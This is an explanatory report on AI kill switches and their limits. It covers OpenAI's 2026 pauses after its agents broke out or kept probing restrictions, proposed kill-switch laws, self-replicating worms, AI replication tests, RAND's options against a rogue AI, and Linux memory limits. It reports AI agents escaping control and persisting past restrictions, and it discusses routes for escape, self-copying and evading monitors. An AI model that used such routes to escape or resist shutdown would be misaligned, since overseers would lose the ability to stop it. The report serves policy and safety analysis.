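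These figures are invented, and a real reviewer will know neither *p* nor *H* well. A company will also set the threshold too high if it counts only its own losses, because it bears most of *C* while much of *H* may fall on strangers, such as the owners of a computer system that an agent breaks into.

### What a stop costs

Monitoring a model takes computing power before anyone stops it. OpenAI said its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The monitoring covers all training and evaluation with tools for models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, and every use of a later model, Astra.

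Pausing research is more disruptive. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused inference with its most advanced models for research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI says it restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could resume, some only after further changes. It says meeting its new security standards has brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

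Stopping a model that serves the public also disrupts its customers. The outage of December 2024 affected ChatGPT, the video generator Sora, and the interface that other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their products. A business that has replaced its staff or older software with a model may have nothing to fall back on. Like the operator of the chemical reactor, it needs to plan ahead for a safe way to run without the program in an emergency.

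Resuming a paused system can also do damage. OpenAI describes an incident in which a software circuit breaker had paused part of the system that assigns computers to models. During the pause, automated changes based on outdated information kept queuing up. When the circuit breaker was released, the changes all took effect at once and temporarily removed several inference engines from service. The disruption lasted about half an hour.

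### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI has stopped its own best model more than once, although these costs give a company reason not to. It paused in July and again after the September incident, this time stopping certain training, evaluation and inference activities in which its most capable models used tools. The Insider reports that training resumed on 1 October, with the models disconnected from the internet.

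OpenAI had also halted internal access to a model built for long, open-ended tasks. According to IT Brief New Zealand, a technology news site, the model's persistence made it useful in mathematics but led it to keep probing after it met a restriction. OpenAI found the failures during a limited internal trial, added tests based on them, rebuilt parts of its monitoring and then restored access with restrictions.

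The pauses show that a leading developer can halt its most valuable work for days or longer without being forced to. They are weaker evidence that it would do so in time. OpenAI acted after its agents had broken out or disobeyed, and it could choose the scope and length of each pause. Pausing would be harder if it let a competitor overtake the company, or if the only reason to pause were an ambiguous alert.

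### Laws that would require an off switch

A bill in the United States Congress would make it a legal requirement to be able to stop an AI model. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and that Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends in early January.

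The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a company to be able to stop an AI system's inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down completely. It would apply to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

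The bill also lets the Secretary order a company to act after a "covered incident". The main kinds are:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

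Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself, as the government would have no direct access to its servers. The company would also preserve the model's weights and records and confirm that it had complied, and officials would then check. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, though this would not suspend the order, and it could go to court within 60 days. Fines could reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

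The bill's wording leaves several gaps on reliability. It sets no maximum time for a stop, requiring only that the company carry out its duties "as soon as practicable" after an order. It also doesn't require regular tests of the switch, although the department's later rules might. A technical defect that puts a company in breach doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. A company might therefore face no penalty if a programming error made its switch fail in an emergency.

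A covered incident must also occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming is deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws). Broadband Breakfast notes that the Hugging Face breach, which prompted the bill, began inside such a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill might therefore not have applied to it. It is also unclear whether the bill would cover the September incident, because the text doesn't specify whether a training run counts as structured testing.

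On 16 September Senator John Kennedy asked the Senate for unanimous consent to fast-track a rival proposal, his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States and let the company decide when to use it. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul blocked the request by objecting. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead, but Kennedy refused because he thought another study would cause delay.

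The next Congress may return to the idea of mandatory kill switches. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees support in both parties for some AI rules, including this one, but expects divided government to make their scope and timing uncertain.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September that gave state agencies until 16 November to report on whether a mandatory kill switch for the most advanced models was feasible. The order itself imposes no switch, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026). The order revives part of SB 1047, a bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reports that the bill would have required developers to be able to carry out a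 full shutdown promptly.

Part of the California study addresses a weakness of the federal bill. La Nación's *Gavin Newsom avanza con una ley que busca “Apagar la IA”* reports that the order raises the possibility of an independent organisation continuously verifying that the switch works.

The British government has rejected a kill-switch amendment. The European Union's AI Act already contains a narrower requirement. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them with a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a safe state. "High-risk" refers mainly to uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and the operation of critical infrastructure, so the article doesn't cover a large general-purpose model merely because it is powerful.

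### Whether governments should require one

Supporters of a mandate, including Lieu when he introduced his bill, argue that AI systems increasingly take actions and that someone must have clear authority to shut down a dangerous one. Another reason for a mandate is that a company that bears only part of the harm will tend to spend too little on its switch and use it too late. The September incident also shows that an automatic stop may fail even at a company with a large safety budget.

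Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, argues in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government is "very unlikely" to be able to use a kill-switch law immediately to deal with a cyber intrusion. The bill's timetable supports him, because a swarm of agents can do its damage in an afternoon. A company has up to 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, and the Secretary must establish that an incident has occurred and consult two other officials before giving an order.

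This objection applies much more strongly to the emergency power than to the duty to build a switch, because a company can use its own switch without waiting for the federal government. The government's power would matter mainly if a company refused to stop a system or if the harm continued for weeks.

Thierer also fears that companies would meet the legal standard and do no more, leaving "a sort of false baseline of safety". This worry is reasonable because the bill's text sets no time limit and requires no testing, but it supports a more exact standard as much as it supports having none. Reason believes that years of approvals and paperwork held back the commercial drone industry in the United States. Its comparison with that industry is less convincing, because the bill requires no approval before a company releases a model.

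Paul objected on grounds of breadth, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The House bill's cost and revenue thresholds largely avoid this problem, but a hospital using a covered model could still lose it if the government ordered a shutdown. Under the bill, the Secretary must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, and whether to require companies to be able to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the model. An earlier version may have the same fault, so a backup from another company would be safer.

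An official who can shut down a dangerous model can also misuse that power to threaten a company for political reasons. The bill offers some protection by requiring a proportionate response, a report to Congress and access to the courts. But the order takes effect before any judge sees it, because otherwise it would come too late to stop anything.

On balance, the case for requiring a tested switch is stronger than the case for letting the government order its use. Building one costs little compared with training a model, and OpenAI's adoption of Control Room suggests that it is technically feasible for research jobs. However, the switch works only on inference engines that the company controls, no matter who gives the order.

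## Programs that copy themselves to other machines

Once a program has copied itself to machines outside the company's control, someone has to find and stop each copy, because any copy that keeps running can make more.

### The chance that no copy survives

If each attempt to stop a copy succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *N* copies stop with probability *p*^*N*. A switch with *p* = 0.999 would be excellent for a single program. With 1,000 copies, 0.999^1,000 is about 0.37, so at least one copy survives about 63% of the time. A 99% chance of stopping all 1,000 requires a switch that fails only about once in 100,000 attempts.

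An operator can't stop a copy without knowing where it is, so *p* also includes the chance of finding it. If the search misses one copy in a hundred, the chance of stopping all thousand copies is about 1 in 23,000, even if the off switch always works. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that engineers already try to design software with no single point of failure. Many commercial services therefore run as several copies and survive the loss of any one machine.

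Shared failures make a backup switch less useful, but they can help the operator when there are many copies. If one message either stops every copy or stops none, the chance of stopping them all is *p*, however many there are. The operator is less likely to stop at least one copy than if the copies failed to stop independently, but more likely to stop all of them.

### Regrowth and decline

A single surviving copy needs ten doublings to get back to about 1,000 copies, since 2^10 = 1,024. If the number of copies doubles every three days, this takes a month.

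If each copy of a program makes new copies at an average rate of *b* per day, and defenders remove each copy at a rate of *r* per day, then the expected number of copies after *t* days is *N*₀e^((*b* − *r*)*t*), where *N*₀ is the starting number. This number falls only if *r* is greater than *b*. If the copies would double every three days without removal, *b* is about 0.23, so to reduce their number, defenders must have at least a 21% chance of removing each copy every day, including copies nobody has found yet.

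Even when a program copies itself faster than defenders can remove it, they may remove a lone surviving copy before it spreads. In the standard model of random births and deaths, a copy and all its descendants eventually die out with probability *r*/*b*, where *r* is the rate at which each copy is removed and *b* is the rate at which it makes new copies. If copying is twice as fast as removal, the probability of dying out is 1 in 2 for one surviving copy and 1 in 1,024 for ten.

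Defenders can also reduce *b* by protecting the machines that a copy could move to. If *b* starts at four times *r* and is proportional to the number of vulnerable machines, fixing more than three-quarters of them would make the number of copies fall, even without faster removal. *Can't we just unplug it?* describes removing or protecting resources as the main way to halt anything that expands, but notes that people often have to wait for the resources to run out, as with some wildfires, or learn to live with the problem, as with endemic diseases.

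### The Xerox worm

An early worm got out of control at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where more than 100 computers shared a network. Shoch and Hupp (1982) explain in *The "Worm" Programs* that they wanted to use machines that stood idle at night. Each part of a worm ran on a different machine and exchanged status reports with the others. If one part stopped reporting, the others found an idle machine and sent it a copy of the program. The worm could load the program only onto machines that accepted its request.

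Researchers left a small worm running overnight and found dozens of crashed machines in the morning. They suspected that one copy had become corrupted on its way between machines, so that every machine that loaded it crashed and the worm kept searching for replacements. They couldn't tell which machines were still running the worm, and some of the machines that might have been were in locked rooms.

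Shoch and Hupp had prepared for this with a separate program, which sent a message over the network that stopped every running copy. The message worked because they had also written the worm and because it could reach every live copy. People still had to restart the 100 crashed machines by hand.

Later they added a "worm watcher", a program that monitored the network and could shrink or shut down a worm that grew past a set limit. They also found that cutting a network in two could make a worm grow. If a worm had one part on each side of the cut, each part would lose contact with the other and start a replacement for it, so there were two worms when the connection came back.

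### Worms without a cooperative author

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released a worm onto the Internet with no way to command it to stop. The worm checked whether a machine already had a copy, but Morris programmed it to disregard the result one time in seven so that administrators couldn't keep it out with a fake copy. Copies piled up until machines stalled. By a rough estimate, the worm infected 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the Internet. Restarting a machine removed the worm, but other infected machines soon put it back. A friend of Morris sent out instructions for stopping it, but they reached most sites too late to help because the worm had disrupted the network that carried them.

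Slammer, a worm of only 376 bytes, appeared on 25 January 2003. At first the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds, and within ten minutes the worm had reached most of the roughly 75,000 vulnerable machines. At the initial speed, one remaining copy becomes about a thousand in 85 seconds, so no procedure that waits for a human decision can keep the removal rate *r* above the copying rate *b*. Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw six months earlier. Slammer existed only in working memory, so a restart removed it, but the machine also needed the fix or a network filter to avoid reinfection.

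The worm WannaCry, which spread on 12 May 2017, encrypted people's files and demanded payment. Each copy first tried to contact an unregistered web address and exited if it got an answer. The usual explanation is that its creators wanted it to detect the artificial environments in which researchers study malicious software, because these often answer every request. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered the address to track the worm and found that he had stopped most of its spread.

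This accidental kill switch was fail-open, since a copy that got no answer kept running. It didn't protect machines on networks that blocked the address, and attackers tried to knock the address offline to revive the worm. Registering the address also didn't decrypt any files or repair the flaw that WannaCry exploited. Within days, other people had released versions with a different address or with no check at all.

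### What a copy of an AI model needs

An AI model needs much more than a worm does to run on another machine. It needs its weights, an inference engine, and hardware with enough memory and speed to run them. It also needs money for the hardware and electricity, or stolen access to them. The table gives the time to send each program over a connection of 100 million bits per second, assuming two bytes for each of a model's parameters (the numbers in its weights).

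| Program | Size | Time to send one copy |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 376 bytes | Far less than a second |
| Model with 9 billion parameters | 18 gigabytes | 24 minutes |
| Model with 1 trillion parameters | 2 terabytes | 44 hours |

Sending two terabytes takes long enough and uses enough of the connection that a network monitor has a fair chance of catching it. The smaller file is about the size of a few films, so a monitor is less likely to catch it.

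An agent can copy itself to another machine without copying its model. *Personality self-replicators*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes agents that copy their instructions and stored memories and send requests to a commercial model. These copies can run on almost any computer, but they all depend on one provider, which can stop them all by refusing their requests. As freely available models improve, such agents could switch to a model they run themselves, and the provider could no longer stop them.

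### What replication tests have measured

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built RepliBench, a set of 20 tests of the skills a model needs to replicate itself. They cover obtaining weights and computing power, copying a model onto a new machine and keeping it running there. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the tests. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto machines and keep access to them.

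A model that succeeds at separate tasks may not be able to do them in sequence. If it had to complete four stages and succeeded at each 60% of the time, it would get through all four in 13% of attempts, though a real program might be able to retry a failed stage. AISI says its tasks are simplified versions of the real ones and that a model would also have to avoid detection throughout. It judged that the models of the time were unlikely to succeed in the real world. AISI found no evidence yet that models try to replicate spontaneously, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

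A later experiment tested the whole chain. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, reports that an agent found vulnerabilities about 80% of the time, exploited them about 53% of the time, and then copied itself 88% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives an overall success rate of about 37%. The researchers supplied ready-made tools for the copying step, so the 37% probably overstates what the agent could have done alone.

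Clark calls the overall success rate poor enough to leave room for measuring improvement in future models, but a program can spread even if most of its attacks fail, as long as each copy makes more than one new copy, on average, before someone removes it. At a 37% success rate per target, a copy that attacked three machines would make about 1.1 new copies on average.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a study on 12 October 2026 about small models and poorly secured household devices. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps in self-replication but struggled to complete the whole sequence, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. A model called GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests from which Anthropic had removed some security steps. Gulf News' *AI could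 soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* reports that a model with nine billion parameters ran on eight of the nine hardware types tested, and that the experiments did not show an autonomous AI system spreading across real household devices.

Anthropic expected that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, and that copies carrying their own weights would follow soon after. This forecast extrapolates from simplified tests, so it could easily be wrong by a year or more. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the subject, which is a reason to want independent tests but doesn't make the results false. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that the warning concerns cheap, freely available models, which compete with the ones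 Anthropic sells.

Anthropic thinks such copies might take days to double in number. People could respond to growth that slow, but they don't inspect their televisions or ovens every day, and many cheap devices never receive security updates. A 21% daily chance of removal may be harder to achieve on these devices than on a company's servers.

All these tests measure parts of *b*, the rate of copying. They reveal very little about *r*, the rate of removal, because nobody was trying to find and remove the copies. Estimating *r* would take an exercise in which defenders hunt for copies on an isolated network of realistic machines. The tests also don't show how long a copy could keep paying for its hardware, or whether a model would try to replicate without instructions.

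### Whether scarce hardware makes large models easier to stop

The Slammer worm could run on any machine with the right flaw, but the largest AI models need servers with many specialised chips. A fairly small number of companies own most of these servers, and they can stop any job running on them without the model's cooperation. The cost also makes copies hard to hide. If a server that can run one copy rents for $20 an hour, a thousand copies cost $480,000 a day. Someone would have to pay that bill, or the copies would have to occupy a thousand servers without the data centre's owner noticing.

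In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for the research institute RAND, Vermeer (2025) argues that an AI system running on stolen machines might have to gather computing power from many different devices and get past their defences, while its opponents could use whole data centres.

Chips could enforce a limit. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would not run without valid authorisation, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says they would need hardening against sophisticated attacks, and countries would have to coordinate to ensure that all cutting-edge chips included it. If the licences expired, the chips would act as a dead-man's switch, stopping a copy without anyone having to find it. But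 a model small enough to run on a television would not need a licensed chip, and any unlicensed chips already in use would keep working.

Scarcity also helps less if an operator notices an escape too late or a chip owner doesn't want to stop the copy. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page accompanying *If Anyone Builds It*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI would hide its plans until it could escape, and might then find refuge in a hostile state's data centre or run smaller copies on stolen computers. The likelihood of this depends on abilities that nobody has yet demonstrated, but refuge in a data centre requires only an owner who finds the model useful, which could be a government or a criminal group.

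The argument from scarcity is therefore strong for the largest models but weak for small ones. The important threshold is the size of the smallest model that can replicate without help, and this size will shrink as small models improve and models of a given ability need less memory.

### Global measures against a rogue AI

Vermeer examined what the United States could do alone and at short notice if a dangerous AI had already spread around the world. He considered three options that might have global reach and left out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre.

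One option for stopping such a program is to detonate nuclear warheads in space, producing an electromagnetic pulse that could damage electronics on the ground. A single blast can affect more than a million square kilometres, but the field would exceed 75% of its peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the Earth's land at that strength would take around 150 detonations, with gaps between them for the atmosphere to recover. A windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field inside to a tenth of its strength outside, so data centres might survive while the power grid failed. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the blasts for the start of a war.

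Shutting down the Internet would aim to stop the AI from spreading and to prevent its copies from coordinating. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- Withdraw the routes that networks announce to one another. This would require control of nearly all the largest network companies, most of which are probably outside the United States.
- Disable the root servers of the domain name system, which translates web addresses into numerical ones. Nine of the twelve organisations that run them have their headquarters in the United States. Stored records would keep many sites reachable for about a day, however, and an AI system could use numerical addresses directly.
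- Disconnect the physical links. Closing the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private cables and satellites would remain.

Shutting down the Internet would slow copying (*b*) but would not speed up removal (*r*). Existing copies would keep running while people tried to find them without the Internet, and hospitals, banks and power companies would lose services they depend on. The Xerox worm also shows that copies may make replacements when they lose contact with each other.

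Vermeer's remaining option is to release other software against the rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves across the machines it runs on and use up their computing power, while "hunter/killer AI" would find and delete it. He thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options, but they don't exist yet and people could lose control of them too. Vermeer would ideally give the vermin a kill switch, but notes that the rogue AI might find and use it. Restrictions that keep a hunter/killer AI under human control might also leave it too weak to defeat the rogue AI.

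Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, which makes preventing a crisis more important, and that governments should plan and coordinate before one occurs. He considered only measures that one country could take at short notice, so his pessimism doesn't apply to a coordinated effort by many data-centre owners, which might do much better at less cost.

Officials would also have to know whether an attack came from an AI or from people. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that attribution emerged as a key need when RAND simulated a White House meeting about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Shutting down networks to stop an AI would be a serious mistake if the attackers were people.

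### Weights that are already public

Some companies publish a model's weights so that anyone can download and run them. An off switch controlled by the company then has very little effect. The company can stop running the model on its own servers and withdraw the download, but people who already have the file can keep using it and share copies, so the model can spread without copying itself.

A publisher can't solve this by putting a stop check in the inference engine, since users can remove the check or run the weights with a different engine. It could train the model to stop when it receives a certain phrase, but users could probably remove that training too, since AISI found that people can cheaply remove a model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. If someone finds a weakness in the model after release, the publisher can correct it in later versions but not in the copies people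 already have.

In 2025, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best private ones in general ability. If a private model can replicate itself, downloadable models could therefore gain that ability within a year, unless their publishers deliberately keep it out. AISI reports early evidence that removing certain harmful material from the training data can prevent a model from learning dangerous skills while preserving useful ones, but it is unclear how precisely this works, and it has to be done before release.

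After a model is released, stopping it depends on the owners of the machines running it. Cloud companies can end jobs that run a dangerous model, and device makers can fix the flaws through which copies spread. If the owner of a private computer wants to keep a copy running, stopping it may require a court order or a police raid.

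## How operating systems and language runtimes limit memory

A memory limit, unlike an off switch, takes effect without anyone having to notice a problem. Someone sets the limit in advance, and when a program reaches it, the software enforcing the limit denies the program more memory, slows it down or ends it. How well this works depends on which memory the software counts and whether the program can get memory that isn't counted.

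### From a request to physical memory

A program written in C gets memory by calling malloc, a library function that runs inside the program's process. malloc keeps a pool of memory called the heap and meets small requests from it without involving the kernel. When the pool runs low, malloc makes a system call to extend it. According to the Linux man-pages' *malloc(3)*, the usual version requests a separate region for any block larger than 128 kB.

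If the kernel agrees, the process receives a range of addresses with no physical memory behind it. Each process has its own address space, and the processor translates these addresses into locations in the memory chips, one page at a time. A page on a PC is usually 4 KiB (4,096 bytes). Packt's *User space memory layout*, part of a programming guide, uses a request for 1 MiB, or 256 such pages, as its example. The steps are:

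1. The program calls malloc, which asks the kernel for a new region.
2. The kernel checks the request against any limits on address space and returns the region's first address.
3. The program writes to a page in the region. There is no physical page there yet, so the processor pauses the program and passes control to the kernel. This event is a page fault.
4. The kernel finds a free physical page, counts it against any limit on physical memory, connects it to the address and lets the program continue.

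If the program writes to only ten of the 256 pages, it uses 40 KiB of physical memory. Reading a page it hasn't written to uses almost none, because the kernel maps the address to a shared page full of zeros, as the Linux kernel documentation's *Concepts overview* explains.

Programs often request more memory than they use, so Linux normally lets them reserve more than the machine has. The Linux kernel documentation's *Overcommit Accounting* describes three policies. The default refuses only obviously excessive requests. Another grants every request, which suits some scientific programs with huge, mostly empty tables. The strict policy caps the total reserved at half the machine's physical memory, by default, plus its swap space, which is disk space the kernel moves data to when memory is short. Under this policy, programs on a machine with 16 GiB of memory and 4 GiB of swap could reserve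 up to 12 GiB in total.

The policy affects when a program runs into a memory shortage. Under the strict policy, a shortage usually causes a request for memory to fail, and a well-written program can respond by saving its work or requesting less. Under the other two, the request may succeed and the shortage may appear later, when the program writes to a page. An ordinary write can't report a failure, so the kernel has to free some memory or kill a process.

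### Limits on one process

Linux lets a program or an administrator cap the memory of a single process with the setrlimit system call. The most useful cap, RLIMIT_AS, limits the process's address space. When a request would exceed it, the kernel refuses and malloc reports that it is out of memory, according to the Linux man-pages' *getrlimit(2)*. The process keeps running, but it will probably crash if its code doesn't check for the error.

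Because RLIMIT_AS counts reserved addresses, it can stop a program that uses little memory. Some language runtimes reserve many gigabytes of addresses at startup and would fail under a cap well above the memory they actually use. RLIMIT_RSS is described as a cap on the physical memory a process occupies, but it has had no effect since the early 2000s, although Linux still accepts the setting without an error.

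A third cap, RLIMIT_DATA, covers the heap and other program data. Before kernel version 4.7, it did not count the separate regions that malloc requests for large blocks, so a program could stay under the cap by allocating its memory in blocks larger than 128 kB.

An ordinary process can lower its own hard limit but can't raise it again, though a process with administrator privileges can remove the limit.

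The main weakness is that each process has its own limit. A child process inherits its parent's limit, but the kernel doesn't add their memory together. A program with a cap of 1 GiB can start 99 children and use 100 GiB in total without any process exceeding its limit. An administrator can cap the number of processes, and a cap of 20 would reduce the total to 20 GiB. However, Linux counts processes per user and includes threads, the parallel strands of work within a process. A cap low enough to protect the machine may stop a legitimate program that needs many threads.

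### Limits on a group of processes

Control groups give many processes one shared memory allowance. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), the Linux kernel's official description of the feature, describes a tree of groups in which every new process starts in the group of the process that created it. If a group is capped at 1 GiB, a hundred processes in it share that 1 GiB. A group further down the tree can have a tighter limit, but the limits above it still apply.

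Each group has two main memory settings, and neither limits anything until an administrator sets it.

- **memory.high** slows the group down. When the group passes this level, the kernel delays its processes and makes them free memory, for example by discarding cached copies of files. The kernel doesn't kill anything, and usage can still climb above the level in extreme conditions.
- **memory.max** is the hard limit. If the group reaches it and the kernel can't free enough memory, the kernel kills a process in the group. Usage may go over even this limit for a short time.

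Heo recommends memory.high as the main control, with a separate program monitoring the group. If an administrator sets memory.high to 900 MiB and memory.max to 1 GiB, a program with a memory leak (a fault that makes it keep memory it no longer needs) will slow down when it reaches 900 MiB. The monitor then has time to grant more memory or end the job. Without the monitor, a faulty program may run very slowly for days.

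Swap has a separate setting, memory.swap.max, which is also unlimited by default. On a machine with 8 GiB of swap, a group with a memory.max of 1 GiB could hold up to 9 GiB of data, although reading the data in swap would be slow. An administrator who wants to limit the group's total has to cap both memory and swap.

Administrators can let another user manage part of the tree. That user can divide the allowance among subgroups but, if the administrator has set the file permissions correctly, can't increase it or move processes out. A program with full administrator rights on the machine can rewrite the limit.

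### How the kernel chooses what to kill

When memory runs out, Linux's out-of-memory killer, or OOM killer, kills the process with the highest score on a scale from 0 to 1,000. According to the Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_oom_score_adj(5)*, the score is roughly the share of the allowed memory that the process is using, so a process using half of it scores 500. The allowed memory is the whole machine's memory if the machine has run out, or a group of processes' memory limit if that group has reached it.

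This rule can easily pick the wrong process. Suppose a machine with 16 GiB of memory and no swap runs a database that properly uses 8 GiB and a faulty program that has leaked 6 GiB. When memory runs out, the database scores 500 and the faulty program 375, so the kernel kills the database. An administrator can prevent this by adding a number between −1,000 and 1,000 to any process's score. Adding 200 to the faulty program's score raises it to 575, so the kernel kills that program instead. Subtracting 1,000 from the database's score exempts it.

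A program that splits itself into many processes is also less likely to be killed under this rule. If it holds 10 GiB in 100 equal processes, each scores about 6 on the same machine, while a photo editor using 2 GiB scores 125, so Linux kills the editor first. Until version 2.6.36, Linux raised the score of a process that had started many child processes, according to the Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_oom_score(5)*.

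Group limits avoid most of this trouble. When a group reaches memory.max, the kernel picks a process to kill only from that group, so a leak there can't get a database in another group killed as long as the machine still has memory left. An administrator can also have the kernel kill all the group's processes together, so that a service isn't left partly running. This setting doesn't apply to processes with an adjustment of −1,000, which the kernel still won't kill.

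As with any forced kill, a supervisor may restart the victim, and the leak then begins again.

### Heap caps in language runtimes

Many programs rely on a language runtime to manage memory instead of calling malloc directly. The Java runtime, for example, allocates memory for a program and periodically runs a garbage collector to free whatever the program can no longer reach. The person starting the program can cap the heap with an option such as `-Xmx1g`, which sets the limit to 1 GiB. When the heap is full, the runtime runs the collector. If that doesn't free enough memory, the runtime throws an OutOfMemoryError, which the program can catch, so it may continue running.

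Java's heap cap does not limit the memory used by its threads, its compiled code or libraries written in other languages, so a process with a 1 GiB heap may use considerably more. A careful operator therefore sets the control group's memory limit well above the heap cap. If the two are equal, the kernel may kill the process before the runtime can report an out-of-memory error.

In the Go programming language, the memory limit is a target. As usage approaches it, the runtime collects garbage more often, but it lets the program exceed the limit if its data won't fit. Go also restricts the collector to about half of the available processor time, because a program that only collected garbage would do no useful work.

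Some operators rely on a separate program that checks memory use at intervals and restarts any program that exceeds a threshold. Between checks, a program can exceed the threshold by as much as its growth rate times the interval. A program that takes 2 GiB per second can take 20 GiB between checks ten seconds apart, enough to exhaust many machines. The kernel's group limits don't have this delay because the kernel counts pages as it supplies them.

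Heap caps contain mistakes in ordinary code well, but they are weak against malicious code. The runtime enforces the cap from within the process it is supposed to limit, and a library in another language can call malloc without going through the runtime. If the program can start other programs, it can also start a second copy of the runtime with a higher cap.

### WebAssembly's declared maximum

WebAssembly, a format for compiled code that browsers and some servers run, limits memory more strictly. A WebAssembly program, or module, normally keeps its data in a linear memory, a single row of bytes numbered from zero. The module declares the memory's initial size and, optionally, a maximum, in 64 KiB pages. With 32-bit addresses, the memory can't exceed 4 GiB, or 65,536 pages. A newer 64-bit version allows far more.

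To get more memory, the module runs the `memory.grow` instruction with the number of pages to add. Suppose it declared 10 pages at the start and a maximum of 100. A request for 90 more succeeds and returns the old size, 10. A request for 91 instead would bring the total to 101, so the engine running the module refuses it and returns −1. If the module tries to read or write beyond the current end of its memory, the engine stops the module.

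A module has no instruction for making a system call. It can affect the outside world only through functions that the host, the engine's operator, supplies, so it can't bypass the engine to get memory. This comes much closer than a Java heap cap to meeting Anderson's condition that a check always be invoked. The engine is therefore part of the trusted computing base, and an error in its bounds checks could expose the rest of the process's memory.

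Whoever builds the module declares its maximum memory, so a hostile author can declare the full 4 GiB or omit the maximum. The host should set its own limit, which is possible because engines may refuse growth before memory reaches the declared maximum. It should also limit how many copies of a module can run at once, since each normally has its own memory. 100 copies with 1 GiB each can use 100 GiB in total, and the same problem arises when an administrator caps 100 processes separately.

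### Reserving all memory at the start

Strictly, bounded allocation means that a program reserves all its memory when it starts and never allocates more. In *The Power of 10*, Holzmann (2006) proposed ten rules for safety-critical code at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds and operates spacecraft. The third rule forbids allocating memory after the program has initialised. Holzmann argues that allocators and garbage collectors can slow a program unpredictably, and that programmers make mistakes with them, such as forgetting to free memory or using memory they have already freed.

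A program also needs a stack, where each function keeps its working data while it runs. The stack grows whenever one function calls another. Holzmann therefore bans recursion, in which a function calls itself directly or through other functions. Without recursion, every chain of calls has an end, and a tool can calculate the most stack that the program could ever need. If function *f* needs *w*(*f*) bytes for itself, then the maximum for *f* and everything it calls is

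*S*(*f*) = *w*(*f*) + max *S*(*g*),

where the maximum is over all functions *g* that *f* calls, and is zero if it calls none. Suppose that a main routine needs 200 bytes. It calls a radio routine that needs 400 bytes and a navigation routine that needs 600, and the navigation routine calls a filter that needs 1,000. The most the program can use is 200 + 600 + 1,000 = 1,800 bytes, whatever data it receives. If the filter could call itself, the total would depend on how many times it did so.

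The laboratory's later coding standard for C, JPL (2009), made the allocation rule mandatory for mission-critical flight software. A project that wants an exemption must submit a written request with evidence, and experts from outside the project decide on it. On systems without hardware memory protection, the standard also requires safety margins, such as an area beyond each stack filled with a fixed pattern. A monitoring task regularly checks whether anything has overwritten the pattern.

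The drawback of fixed allocation is that programmers have to choose a maximum for everything in advance. If a server must handle up to 500 connections at 2 MiB each, it reserves 1,000 MiB even when only 20 connections are open and 40 MiB would be enough. It also has to reject the 501st connection, however much memory the machine has free. This is acceptable on a spacecraft, where engineers know the tasks beforehand, but it would work badly for a web browser because nobody knows how large the next page will be.

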